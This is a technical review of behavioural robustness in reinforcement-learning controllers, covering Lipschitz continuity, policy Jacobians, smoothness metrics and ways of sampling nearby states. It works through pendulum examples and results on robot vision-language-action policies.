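# Behavioural robustness of learned controllers: measuring and enforcing similar actions in similar states

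## Learned controllers and what behavioural robustness means

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands. A drone's controller, for example, uses the measured rotation to set the motor speeds. Engineers traditionally write the rule for doing this themselves, starting from the physics of the machine. In a learned controller, the rule is a neural network, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters by trial and error, often in simulation, until the commands give good results. This method, called reinforcement learning, is attractive when the machine is hard to tune by hand.

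Training of this kind optimises average results. It does not by itself limit how much the command can differ between two nearly identical situations, so a network that performs well overall can still respond to half a degree of extra tilt with a very different torque. Behavioural robustness means that the controller produces similar actions in similar states. Most of the literature calls this smoothness of the policy, where "policy" is the usual word for the controller's rule.

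### A pendulum as the running example

The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page documents a standard test problem. A rod hangs from a pivot, and the controller must swing it upright and hold it there with a weak motor. The *state* is the full condition of the system at one moment, here the angle θ (zero when the rod is upright) and the angular velocity. The *observation* is what the controller receives, here cos θ, sin θ and the angular velocity. These three numbers determine the state exactly in the simulator, but on a real machine sensor error would make the observed values differ from the true ones. The *action* is a torque between −2 and 2 newton-metres.

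A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each observation, or stochastic, with a probability distribution over actions. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning describes the usual stochastic policy for continuous actions, in which the network outputs a mean action and the program adds Gaussian noise to it. The noise allows different actions to be tried during training. After training, engineers often use the mean alone.

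One run of the pendulum lasts 200 time steps, and the recorded sequence of observations and actions is called a *trace*. At each step the simulator computes a *reward*, −(θ² + 0.1 × velocity² + 0.001 × torque²), so the highest possible reward is zero. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run. Many algorithms use a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

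This formula has no term for changes of torque. Full torque lowers the return by 0.004 per step, or 0.8 over the whole run, whether the motor pushes one way throughout or reverses at every step. The return is therefore a poor way to detect twitchy control. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained pendulum controllers with a standard algorithm, ten times unmodified and ten times with an added smoothness penalty. The mean return was −149.3 without the penalty and −149.0 with it, a gap well inside the confidence intervals. But the mean smoothness score, a frequency-weighted measure of oscillation in which lower is smoother, was 0.984 without the penalty and 0.291 with it.

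### The Lipschitz inequalities

To make "similar states, similar actions" exact, one needs a distance between states and a distance between actions. Write π(s) for the action of a deterministic policy in state s. The *action deviation* between two states is ‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖, where the bars denote the length of a vector. A policy is globally Lipschitz continuous if some number K satisfies

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖s₁ − s₂‖ for all states s₁ and s₂.

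In words: however one picks the two states, the actions are never further apart than K times the distance between the states. The smallest such K is the global Lipschitz constant. The local version asks for less. Around each state there must be some neighbourhood U, with its own constant K(U), such that

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K(U) · ‖s₁ − s₂‖ for all s₁ and s₂ inside U.

The local constant may be small in one region and large in another. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) defines both the local and global constants and gives a practical reason to prefer the local one. No single constant suits every region, so a global limit can keep training from reaching the best policy. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) describes the same trade-off as one between smoothness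 and expressiveness. For example, when the pendulum hangs almost at rest, the best first push from slightly left of the bottom is the mirror image of the best first push from slightly right of it. An ideal policy changes abruptly there, and a low global limit would prevent that change.

K also depends on the distance measure. It has units, such as newton-metres per radian, and rescaling a sensor changes it, so a value of 10 can't be interpreted without knowing the scales. For stochastic policies, the left-hand side becomes a distance between two probability distributions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the Jeffreys divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another) over its two directions. Ahn and colleagues compare the mean actions instead.

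### The policy Jacobian

For a differentiable policy, the derivative gives the sensitivity at a single state. Take the pendulum near upright with its velocity held at zero, so that only the angle matters, and compare two invented policies:

- Policy A sets the torque to −6θ (up to a third of a radian, where the motor reaches its limit).
- Policy B sets it to −2 tanh(30θ), an S-shaped curve that jumps almost from full torque one way to full torque the other.

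At θ = 0, the derivative of A is −6 and that of B is −60. A sensor error of 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, changes A's torque by 0.06 newton-metres and B's by 0.58, more than a quarter of what the motor can deliver. (Derivative times error predicts 0.60 for B, but the curve bends slightly.) The order reverses at θ = 0.2, where B's torque is already at its limit and its derivative has shrunk to about −0.0015. The same error has practically no effect on B's torque there, but still changes A's by 0.06. B's global Lipschitz constant is still 60 because it is determined by the state where B is most sensitive, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which states it covers.

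With several inputs and outputs, the derivative becomes a matrix, the policy Jacobian J. The entry in row i, column j is ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ, the rate at which the i-th component of the action changes with the j-th component of the state. A small change δ in the input changes the action by approximately Jδ. The operator norm of J is the largest factor by which it can stretch any δ, and the largest operator norm over a convex region is the policy's Lipschitz constant there. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) instead penalises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm is easier to compute and never smaller than the operator norm.

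Some methods for stochastic policies differentiate the logarithm of the action's probability. *RobustVLA* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models, large robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. Xie and colleagues point out that, for a Gaussian policy with fixed noise, a penalty on this derivative covers only one direction of the Jacobian per sampled action, so constraining the whole matrix takes many samples.

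Standard algorithms can learn policies like B. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a one-dimensional tracking task with no noise or complicated dynamics, in which the ideal action equals the observed error. The standard algorithms they tried learned policies close to a two-valued switch, and the action oscillated around the goal. Xie and colleagues blame the random noise that training adds to actions, because some of the resulting high-frequency signals happen to earn high reward and the network then learns to reproduce them.

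### Temporal and spatial smoothness

A policy can be insensitive to changes of state in some directions and very sensitive in others, so the literature separates two properties. A policy is temporally smooth if its action changes little between consecutive states in a trace, meaning that ‖π(sₜ₊₁) − π(sₜ)‖ stays small at every step. It is spatially smooth if its action changes little when the state is displaced slightly in any direction, including directions in which the system never moves on its own.

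Ahn and colleagues show what each contributes when the sensors are noisy. Let the observation be the true state plus an error ε. The speed at which the action changes then obeys

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J · ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖.

The first term is the policy's response to the system's real motion, and temporal smoothness keeps it low. The second is the policy's response to noise. The direction of the noise isn't known in advance, so the bound uses the norm of the whole Jacobian, which spatial smoothness keeps low.

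Temporal smoothness does not imply spatial smoothness. Suppose a controller has two inputs and one output, with Jacobian (1, 40), and only the first input moves during a normal run, at one unit per second. The action then changes at one unit per second, and a noise-free simulation would show nothing wrong. But if an error in the second input changes at half a unit per second, it adds 20 units per second to the action's rate of change. Spatial smoothness does imply temporal smoothness as long as the state moves at a moderate speed, because low sensitivity in every direction includes the direction in which the state moves.

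### What twitchy control costs

On hardware the second term is never zero. Kobayashi and Yamanaka describe the usual result as jitter, in which slight observation noise triggers extreme actions that can grow into oscillation or divergence. Kwak and Hwang add that oscillating commands wear components out sooner. Mysore and colleagues encountered this problem on a quadrotor drone. An earlier neural flight controller tracked the pilot's commands fairly well in simulation, but on the real drone its motor signals oscillated at high frequency. The motors overheated, the extra power draw cut the flight time, and some trained controllers could not fly the drone at all.

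Filtering a network's commands after it produces them, as engineers do with classical controllers, has two drawbacks. Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved inconsistently when applied to neural networks, and Xie and colleagues note that filtering also makes the response to disturbances much weaker. Researchers are therefore interested in making the policy itself less sensitive.

### What behavioural robustness is not

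*Closed-loop robustness* is a property of the controller and the machine together. It means that the controlled system keeps performing, or at least stays stable, when something disturbs it. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, use a common definition of stability from control theory, under which the worst-case ratio of total output energy to total input energy must be finite. A smooth policy does not guarantee closed-loop robustness. For example, a policy that always applies zero torque has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it never moves the rod from the bottom.

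Less extreme cases fail too. A tutorial hosted on CoCalc gives the pendulum's equation of motion. With gravity 10 and mass and length both 1, the angular acceleration near upright is about 15θ + 3 × torque. Policy A applies a torque of −6θ, so with some velocity damping added, the sum becomes 15θ − 18θ = −3θ, which pushes the rod back towards upright. A softer policy of −4θ is smoother, but it makes the sum +3θ, so the rod falls. Jin and Lavaei derive stability guarantees from limits on a policy's derivatives, but they assume a machine whose linear part settles down without any control, which is not true of an upright pendulum.

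*Tolerance of changed physics* is another separate property. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a wrong observation of an unchanged state from a change in the machine itself, such as in its mass or length. If the pendulum's mass is doubled, policy A no longer holds it up, although the policy's Lipschitz constant is still 6.

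*Agreement between training runs* is the property most easily mistaken for behavioural robustness, because it too compares actions. Training the same algorithm twice from different random starting points gives two policies, which may earn similar returns and still act differently. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the behavioural consistency of an algorithm as

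V = E over pairs of runs i, j [ E over states s [ D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)) ] ],

where E denotes an average, D is a divergence between action distributions, and the states come from those that the algorithm's policies visit. Lower values mean closer agreement. The formula holds the state fixed and varies the policy; the Lipschitz inequality holds the policy fixed and varies the state. Neither controls the other. One pendulum policy might always begin its swing to the left and another to the right, each of them perfectly smooth, and they would disagree completely at the bottom. Two identical copies of policy B would agree everywhere and still jump.

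Hussing and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two networks to estimate the value of each action during training. Where the estimates differ, the method makes the choice of action more random, which pulls every run towards the same uniform distribution, and it reduces the randomness as the estimates converge. This remedy also has little to do with smoothness. On 18 continuous-control tasks, it cut the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of the return by about half. The researchers warn that consistency needs a second criterion such as return, since an algorithm that always produced the same constant policy would score perfectly. Lipschitz constants need one too, because a constant policy has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

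### Where the idea came from

Control engineers had long expected a workable feedback law to be smooth. In 2018, Jin and Lavaei trained policies with a penalty on the difference between consecutive actions, starting from the intuition that in a stable real-world controller small input changes "should lead to small changes in the output". They related the penalty to "double backpropagation", a much older technique for penalising the gradients of a neural network.

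A second line of work comes from image classification, where researchers found that tiny changes to a picture can drastically change a network's output. Zhang and colleagues cite these adversarial examples, and later attacks on game-playing agents, as their reason for studying false observations. In their setting, an attacker may replace the true state with any member of a *perturbation set*, typically a small neighbourhood of the true state.

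In 2020, both lines of work were extended to deep reinforcement learning as penalties on the policy, but for different reasons. Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from less data. Because physical systems tend to move smoothly from state to state, they could restrict the search to smooth policies and so have fewer to consider. Zhang and colleagues wanted protection against the worst observation an attacker could supply. Mysore and colleagues wanted a controller that could fly a real drone. Their method, CAPS, penalises differences between actions in neighbouring states and between actions at successive steps, because they expected spatial smoothness alone to be insufficient outside the simulator.

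## Measuring how far actions differ

Researchers have to express the difference between two actions as a number before they can penalise it or test a finished controller for it. They use several measures, which can rank the same two controllers in opposite orders. This section takes the pair of states as given, whether it comes from a recorded trace, added noise or a deliberate search.

### Deterministic policies

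For a policy with one action per state, there are three usual quantities:

- the action difference, ‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖
- the ratio, ‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ / ‖s₁ − s₂‖
- the norm of the policy Jacobian, ‖J(s)‖, at a single state s

The action difference has the units of the motor command, so an engineer can compare it directly with what the motor can deliver. But distant states often need different actions, so a sample of widely spaced pairs will show large differences even for a policy that changes gradually. Dividing the action difference by the distance between the states corrects for this. Each ratio is also a lower bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant.

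The Jacobian norm at s is the value the ratio approaches as a second state moves towards s along the most sensitive direction. Computing it doesn't require a second state, but it describes only how the policy behaves very close to s, so it can miss large changes in action slightly farther away. For example, policy B from the pendulum example sets the torque to −2 tanh(30θ). Its curve is almost flat at θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1, and the Jacobian norm is about 0.6 at both angles. But the torques there are +1.99 and −1.99, so the action difference is 3.98 and the ratio is 19.9. Both the norms and the ratio are far below the steepest slope, which has magnitude 60 and occurs at θ = 0, halfway between the two states.

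If an action has several components, their scales also affect the measured difference. Mysore and colleagues use the plain Euclidean distance, in which a component with a wide range can dominate the others. One measure in *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) divides the action change by a typical action scale before computing its length.

### Stochastic policies and discrete actions

For a stochastic policy, write P and Q for the action distributions at s₁ and s₂, with densities p and q. The common measures are

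total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(a) − q(a)| da

Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) da

Jeffreys divergence: ½ KL(P‖Q) + ½ KL(Q‖P)

Total variation lies between 0 and 1. It equals the largest gap between P and Q in the probability of any set of actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit and depends on the order of P and Q; the Jeffreys divergence removes that dependence. (Some authors use the sum of the two directions instead of the average.)

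All three depend on the randomness of the policy as well as on its mean action. Suppose P and Q are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, and their means differ by 0.1. Then KL is 0.1²/(2σ²) in both directions. With σ = 0.5, KL is 0.02 and total variation is 0.08. With σ = 0.05 and the same means, KL is 2 and total variation is 0.68. Training can therefore lower a divergence by making the policy more random, which doesn't help if engineers deploy only the mean action.

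Divergence can also be large between two states in which a robot would behave identically. This can happen when the robot executes the mean action and the two action distributions have equal means but different standard deviations. If the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, KL is 1.1 in one direction and 10.4 in the other, and the Jeffreys divergence is about 5.8.

For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as left, right or wait, the simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of state pairs for which the most probable action differs. The flip rate does not measure how close the choice was. If the probabilities of left and right change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the action flips, although total variation is only 0.02. A change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.51 and 0.49 causes no flip, although total variation is 0.48.

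### The mean, a high percentile and the maximum

A test covers many pairs of states, and its result can depend on how one summarises them. For example, a test might use 100 pairs, with the two states in each pair 0.02 apart. In 99 pairs the actions differ by 0.01, and in the remaining pair they differ by 1.8.

| Summary | Action difference | Ratio to state distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.028 | 1.4 |
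| 95th percentile | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1.8 | 90 |

The mean difference is small, but the largest difference, 1.8 newton-metres, is almost half of the pendulum's torque range. A controller that acts 50 times a second and meets such pairs at random will make this jump about once every two seconds. The 95th percentile is unaffected by the jump. Squaring the differences before averaging gives large values more weight. The root mean square is 0.18, and the one bad pair contributes 99.7% of the sum of squares.

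The maximum shows the jump, but it can only grow as one adds pairs, so a maximum over 100 pairs is not comparable with one over 10,000. Small samples can also easily underestimate it. If one pair in a hundred contains a jump, a random sample of 20 pairs has an 82% chance of missing every jump, and a sample of 100 still has a 37% chance. A single faulty sensor reading, however, can determine the maximum. It is therefore best to report all three summaries and the number of pairs.

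### The smoothness score

When the actions come from successive steps of one trace, one can treat them as a signal and measure how fast it oscillates. Drone engineers usually look for peaks in the signal's frequency spectrum. Mysore and colleagues found that this worked poorly for neural networks, whose signals often had sizeable amplitudes across the whole spectrum and no distinct peak. They proposed a weighted average instead:

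Sm = (2 / (n · f_s)) · Σ Mᵢ fᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n.

Here f_s is the sampling frequency, the number of actions recorded per second. A Fourier transform splits the signal into n waves of different frequencies, where fᵢ is the frequency of the i-th wave and Mᵢ is its amplitude. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so the highest frequency the recording can resolve is f_s/2. The factor 2fᵢ/f_s is the wave's frequency as a fraction of that limit. Sm is the average, over all n waves, of each wave's amplitude multiplied by this fraction.

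For a short example, record eight actions in one second, so that f_s = 8. There are four frequencies, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hertz, so n = 4 and the factor in front of the sum is 2/32 = 1/16. Let a sine wave of height 1 count as amplitude 1. One slow swing per second gives the actions

0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71,

and its score is (1 × 1)/16 = 0.0625. Now add a jitter that alternates between +0.25 and −0.25 at every step:

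0.25, 0.46, 1.25, 0.46, 0.25, −0.96, −0.75, −0.96.

The jitter is a 4-hertz wave of amplitude 0.25, a quarter of the main movement's amplitude. It doubles the score to (1 × 1 + 0.25 × 4)/16 = 0.125.

Sm is proportional to the size of the actions, so multiplying every action by ten multiplies the score by ten, whether the commands grew or only the units changed. The score also depends on the sampling rate and the length of the recording. Sampling the same one-second movement 16 times instead of 8 doubles both n and f_s, which lowers the score from 0.125 to 0.031. Recording for two seconds at the original rate doubles only n, which lowers the score from 0.125 to 0.0625.

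Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, write that a good value of the score does not depend on the control frequency. This is true if the list of actions stays the same and only the time between them changes, because fᵢ and f_s then scale together and cancel. But it is not true when the same physical movement is sampled at two different rates.

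Scores also depend on the software used, because Fourier routines scale amplitudes differently. For pendulum controllers trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and no smoothness penalty, the mean score is 0.77 in Christmann and colleagues' benchmark, 0.469 in that of Ahn and colleagues, and about 0.009 in that of Mysore and colleagues. The controllers differed in quality, which may explain part of the gap, but scaling probably matters more. With amplitudes scaled as in the example above, no torque signal within ±2 can score more than about 0.17 over a 200-step run. (The mean square of the torque is at most 4, so the squared amplitudes sum to at most 8, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the limit.) Ahn and colleagues' value of 0.984 for another pendulum controller must therefore come from a different convention.

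*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) uses a variant that divides by the number of samples minus one instead of by n. Scores are therefore comparable only when the task, recording length and code are the same. Mysore and colleagues themselves warn against comparing scores between problems.

### Other measures of a trace

Control engineers have older measures of the command signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) uses the signal's maximum, the integral of its absolute value, and the integral of its absolute rate of change. *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* (2026) uses the average absolute change from one step to the next, which it calls "action total variation". This measure is unrelated to the total variation between two probability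 distributions.

Step-to-step change is easy to interpret but not very sensitive to fine jitter. In the eight-sample example, adding the jitter raises the average change only from 0.47 to 0.52, while the smoothness score doubles. In the flight-control paper, too, the score showed small high-frequency differences that the time-domain measure did not.

Mai and colleagues also take second and third differences, the discrete counterparts of acceleration and jerk. A third difference multiplies the height of a signal that alternates at every step by eight, so it would turn the jitter of 0.25 into 2, while shrinking the slow swing from a height of 1 to 0.45.

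*ODEAction* (2026) normalises the spectrum to remove the dependence on action scale. Its measure, NSPARC, covers frequencies up to the highest one at which the normalised magnitude is above 0.05.

The choice among these measures can change how policies rank. Mai and colleagues compared seven robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Many such policies output a "chunk" of several future actions at once, and the command can jump when the next chunk begins. Two of the policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, succeeded about equally often (96.6% and 95.8%). X-VLA's average second difference was about twice as large as π0.5's (0.245 against 0.124), but its normalised jumps between chunks were about half as large (0.161 against 0.298).

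Mai and colleagues also count failed runs in which the commands barely changed, because a stalled robot scores very well on smoothness. For an older policy, π0, these runs made up 9.3% of all runs and more than a quarter of failures.

### Why a noise-free trace is not enough

Christmann and colleagues state that they measure oscillation in the actions and not the smoothness of the policy itself. Ahn and colleagues' derivation shows how the two come apart. Suppose first that the policy receives the true state. By the chain rule, the action changes at the rate

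da/dt = J(s) · ds/dt.

Now let the observation be o = s + ε, where ε is the sensor error, a noise model they take from Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*. The observation moves with both the state and the error, so

da/dt = J(o) · ds/dt + J(o) · dε/dt.

The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, and ‖J · v‖ is at most ‖J‖ · ‖v‖ for any vector v. Applying the second rule only to the noise term gives the earlier inequality for noisy sensors. Applying it to both terms gives a looser bound, ‖J(o)‖ · (‖ds/dt‖ + ‖dε/dt‖), which depends on the policy only through its Jacobian norm.

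In a noise-free simulation, dε/dt is zero and only J · ds/dt remains. The trace then contains information about the policy's sensitivity only in the direction of motion, and none while the state is constant.

In an extreme case, a noise-free simulator holds the pendulum's rod exactly upright and at rest. The gentle policy A and the switch-like policy B both apply zero torque at every step, so both have a perfect smoothness score of zero. If the angle sensor then errs by +0.01 and −0.01 radians on alternate steps, B's torque swings almost ten times as widely as A's before the rod has moved noticeably.

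Sensor noise accounts for a larger share of the change in action when the control loop runs faster. Between two steps, the action changes by approximately J · (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ) + J · (εₜ₊₁ − εₜ), where J is the controller's Jacobian, s is the state and ε is the sensor error. If the controller acts twice as often, the state moves about half as far between steps, but the typical difference between two independent sensor errors stays the same.

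Ahn and colleagues' tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, support the same conclusion. Without noise, controllers trained with the penalty of Kwak and Hwang had a better (lower) mean score than controllers built on LipsNet++, 0.655 against 0.886. With errors of up to a fifth of each sensor's usual spread, they had a worse one, 1.401 against 1.177. The confidence intervals at that noise level overlap, so this is only weak evidence of a true reversal.

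Mysore and colleagues saw a larger change on their drone. A controller trained only for temporal smoothness scored about a fifth as high as a conventional hand-tuned controller in simulation, but almost three times as high as the hand-tuned one in real flight. Sensor noise may not be the only cause, because the simulator also left out some of the drone's dynamics.

Testing the policy's response to noise directly can avoid the problem. At each observation that a controller visited, Ahn and colleagues drew ten random errors and computed half the mean squared difference between the actions with and without the error. If the policy is close to linear over such small distances, this value should grow with the square of the noise level. For Hopper controllers trained with their own penalty, the values at noise levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 were 1.04, 4.16 and 16.47 (in units of 10⁻⁴), so they rose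 almost exactly fourfold each time the noise doubled. A switch as sharp as policy B's would break this pattern, because its output stops growing once the error is wider than the switch.

### Comparing whole runs of robot policies

Distances between observations are harder to interpret when the input is a camera image. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel, even though the table and the objects on it haven't moved. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole runs of vision-language-action models instead of single pairs of actions, and examines how a robot's successful runs change when its input or surroundings change.

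They tested three models on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the same tasks in seven ways: camera position, the robot's starting pose, sensor noise, lighting, background, object layout and the wording of the instruction. π0.5 and VLANeXt ran on all four groups of ten tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT ran only on the Spatial group. For every successful run, the researchers computed its duration, the total opening and closing of the gripper, the distance covered by the hand and by the joints, and the jerk of both, with the mean and 95th percentile reported for the hand. For each measure, they then calculated the percentage change in each task's mean from the unmodified version and took the median change over the ten tasks.

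The results for a moved camera on the Spatial tasks show what a success rate leaves out:

| Model | Success, original | Success, camera moved | Duration | Mean hand jerk | 95th-percentile hand jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +48.7% |
| VLANeXt | 99.2% | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +12.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 43.4% | +15.6% | +35.3% | +68.7% |

π0.5 and VLANeXt have nearly the same success rate. But π0.5's successful runs became much slower and jerkier, and its gripper movement rose by 37.8%, compared with 2.5% for VLANeXt. In one successful π0.5 run, the robot dropped the bowl and picked it up again. The roughest moments worsened most for all three models, with the 95th percentile of jerk rising more than the mean.

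Success rates partly reflect these differences in movement. Across 63 combinations of model, task group and change, the drop in success rate had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the increase in gripper movement and 0.43 with the increase in mean hand jerk. But a higher success rate did not guarantee steadier movement. With sensor noise on the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt (76.4% compared with 71.3%), but its mean hand jerk rose by 16.9%, compared with 2.2% for VLANeXt.

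These figures do not measure a policy's Lipschitz constant, because they combine the policy's sensitivity with the behaviour of the whole control loop. A small difference early in a run takes the arm to a different place, so every later action responds to a different state. Some of the change may also be appropriate, since a robot that starts further from the object has to move further. Each model is compared with its own unmodified behaviour, so a model that was already jerky could show a small percentage increase.

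The measurements cover only successful runs, and this selection may explain why those runs sometimes varied less when the lighting changed. Moving the camera made successful runs more varied in duration, jerk and gripper movement for every model and task group. But on one group of tasks, changing the lighting reduced the spread of gripper movement by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt. Higham and colleagues suggest that runs in which the robot fumbles and recovers may have become failures, leaving only clean runs in the sample. The policies may instead have become more uniform, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

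## Choosing which states to compare

Any sensitivity figure computed from recorded runs depends on how the distance between states is measured and which pairs of states are compared. Changing either can alter the figure severalfold or reverse the ranking of two controllers, even though the controllers have not changed.

### What counts as near

Two linear policies, C and D, control a pendulum near upright. C sets the torque to −(9θ + ω) and D sets it to −(6θ + 5ω), where θ is the angle in radians and ω is the angular velocity in radians per second. With Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of each policy is the length of its weight vector. This is √(9² + 1²) = 9.1 for C and √(6² + 5²) = 7.8 for D, so D appears smoother.

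If the angle sensor instead reports degrees while the gyroscope still reports radians per second, the angle weights shrink by a factor of 57.3, to 0.16 for C and 0.10 for D. The velocity weights stay at 1 and 5, and the Lipschitz constants become 1.0 for C and 5.0 for D. C now appears five times as smooth as D, although neither controller's torque has changed in any situation.

The usual remedy is to divide each reading by its standard deviation over a set of traces, which cancels the units. If the standard deviation is 0.1 radians for the angle and 0.4 radians per second for the velocity, the constants are 0.98 for C and 2.1 for D, whatever units the sensors use. But the ranking now depends on the traces, because C comes out smoother only if the standard deviation of the velocity is more than about 1.4 times that of the angle.

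All controllers in a comparison need the same scale. Ahn and colleagues measured the spread of each reading in noise-free runs of the controllers trained without a smoothness method, and used those spreads to set the noise for every method. If they had used each controller's own spreads, a controller that barely moved would have been tested with much less noise. Scaling by spread also works badly for a reading that hardly varies in the traces, because an ordinary sensor error then counts as a very large displacement. When the concern is sensor noise, the known accuracy of each sensor is probably a better scale.

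### Behavioural metrics

Coordinates can mislead even after scaling. A robot's foot one millimetre above the floor and the same foot touching it are close in coordinates, but the robot's next movements may be very different. Behavioural metrics instead measure distance by what happens after each state. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, compare several of them. The best known is the bisimulation metric, the smallest distance d that satisfies

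d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ].

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and P is the probability distribution of the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W measures this movement using d itself, so d appears on both sides of the equation. Starting with d = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side solves it. The first pass gives the difference in immediate reward, the second adds the discounted difference one step later, and so on. Two states end up at distance zero if the same actions always lead to the same rewards from both.

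Le Lan and colleagues also describe two variants. *Lax bisimulation* lets an action in one state match a different action in the other. *π-bisimulation* considers only the actions that a policy π takes. Both can be unsuitable for checking whether similar states get similar actions. For example, if the torques are mirrored too, a pendulum tilted slightly to the left and its mirror image have the same reward and mirror-image futures. Their lax distance is therefore zero, and so is their π-distance if the policy treats left and right symmetrically. But the correct torques are opposite, so a rule requiring equal actions at distance zero would prevent the controller from balancing the pendulum. The π-distance is also less suitable for comparing policies, because each policy would have its own measure of distance.

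The choice of metric also decides which policies count as continuous. Le Lan and colleagues give two extreme cases. Every bounded function is Lipschitz if any two different states are at distance 1, and only constant functions are continuous if all states are at distance zero. They also prove that when the states form one connected region and the controller picks from a finite list of actions, a continuous deterministic policy must choose the same action everywhere. A useful controller that chooses between left and right therefore has pairs of nearly identical states in which its choice differs, and a test can only measure how often a run comes close to them.

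Computing a bisimulation distance requires the reward and next-state distribution for every action, but a trace records only the result of the action taken at each step. CAPS (the method of Mysore and colleagues) and the tests by Ahn and colleagues use state coordinates instead.

### Adding noise to a visited state

After choosing a distance measure, the tester needs pairs of states to compare. The simplest way to get them is to take a state from a trace and add random noise. CAPS draws the second state from a Gaussian distribution around the first. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, objects that a Gaussian is unbounded, so a badly chosen width will pair states that ought to have different actions. Ahn and colleagues use uniform noise, which limits the error in each reading to a fixed maximum. The total change in the state also grows with the number of inputs. Noise of 0.01 on each of n inputs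 moves the state by about 0.01 × √n, which is 0.017 for three inputs and 0.1 for a hundred.

Random noise can also produce observations that the system could never generate. The pendulum's controller receives cos θ and sin θ, which are 1 and 0 when the rod is upright. Adding 0.1 to the first number gives 1.1, which is not the cosine of any angle. Kwak and Hwang criticise synthetic neighbours for not following the distribution of states that the system visits.

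How serious this is depends on the purpose of the test. If separate sensors measured the cosine and sine, their errors could easily produce a pair that matches no angle, and the test should include such pairs. If one sensor measures the angle and software computes the cosine and sine, the tester should add the noise to the angle before computing them.

### Using the system's own motion

Kobayashi's L2C2 (short for "locally Lipschitz continuous constraint") sets the size of the neighbourhood from the change between consecutive states in the trace. If the pendulum moves from angle 0.10 and velocity −0.50 to angle 0.08 and velocity −0.40 in one step, the changes are −0.02 and +0.10. L2C2 multiplies each change by its own random number between −1 and 1 and adds the result to the first state. With the random numbers 0.5 and −0.3, the neighbour has angle 0.09 and velocity −0.53. The possible neighbours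 fill a box centred on the first state, with the next state at one corner.

L2C2 sets each reading's displacement as a fraction of how much that reading changed in the step, so differences in units don't matter. But a reading that did not change gets no displacement, and when the system stands still, the box of states being compared shrinks to a point. This happens with a balanced pendulum, where sensor noise is often the main reason the action changes.

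With many inputs, L2C2 also rarely samples the inner part of the box. L2C2 uses the largest of the random fractions as the distance, and Kobayashi and Yamanaka noticed that this is almost always close to 1 when there are many inputs. Its average is n/(n + 1) for n inputs, or 0.75 for three and 0.99 for a hundred. The chance that all the fractions are below one half is one in eight for three inputs and about one in a thousand for ten.

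A simplified version, common in applied work, uses a single random number for all the inputs. Its neighbours all lie on the straight line through the two successive states, so it measures sensitivity only along the direction of motion. Like a noise-free trace, it would miss sensitivity to sideways changes in the state.

Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if the system could have reached both from the same previous state. Suppose the random disturbance in each step is at most σ, and a disturbance of size z moves the next state by at most K · z. Two disturbances can differ by at most 2σ, so two states that follow the same state and action are at most 2Kσ apart. For example, if stray torques on the pendulum stay below 0.1 newton-metres and each newton-metre changes the next velocity by 0.15 radians per second, the possible next velocities lie within 0.03 radians per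 second of each other.

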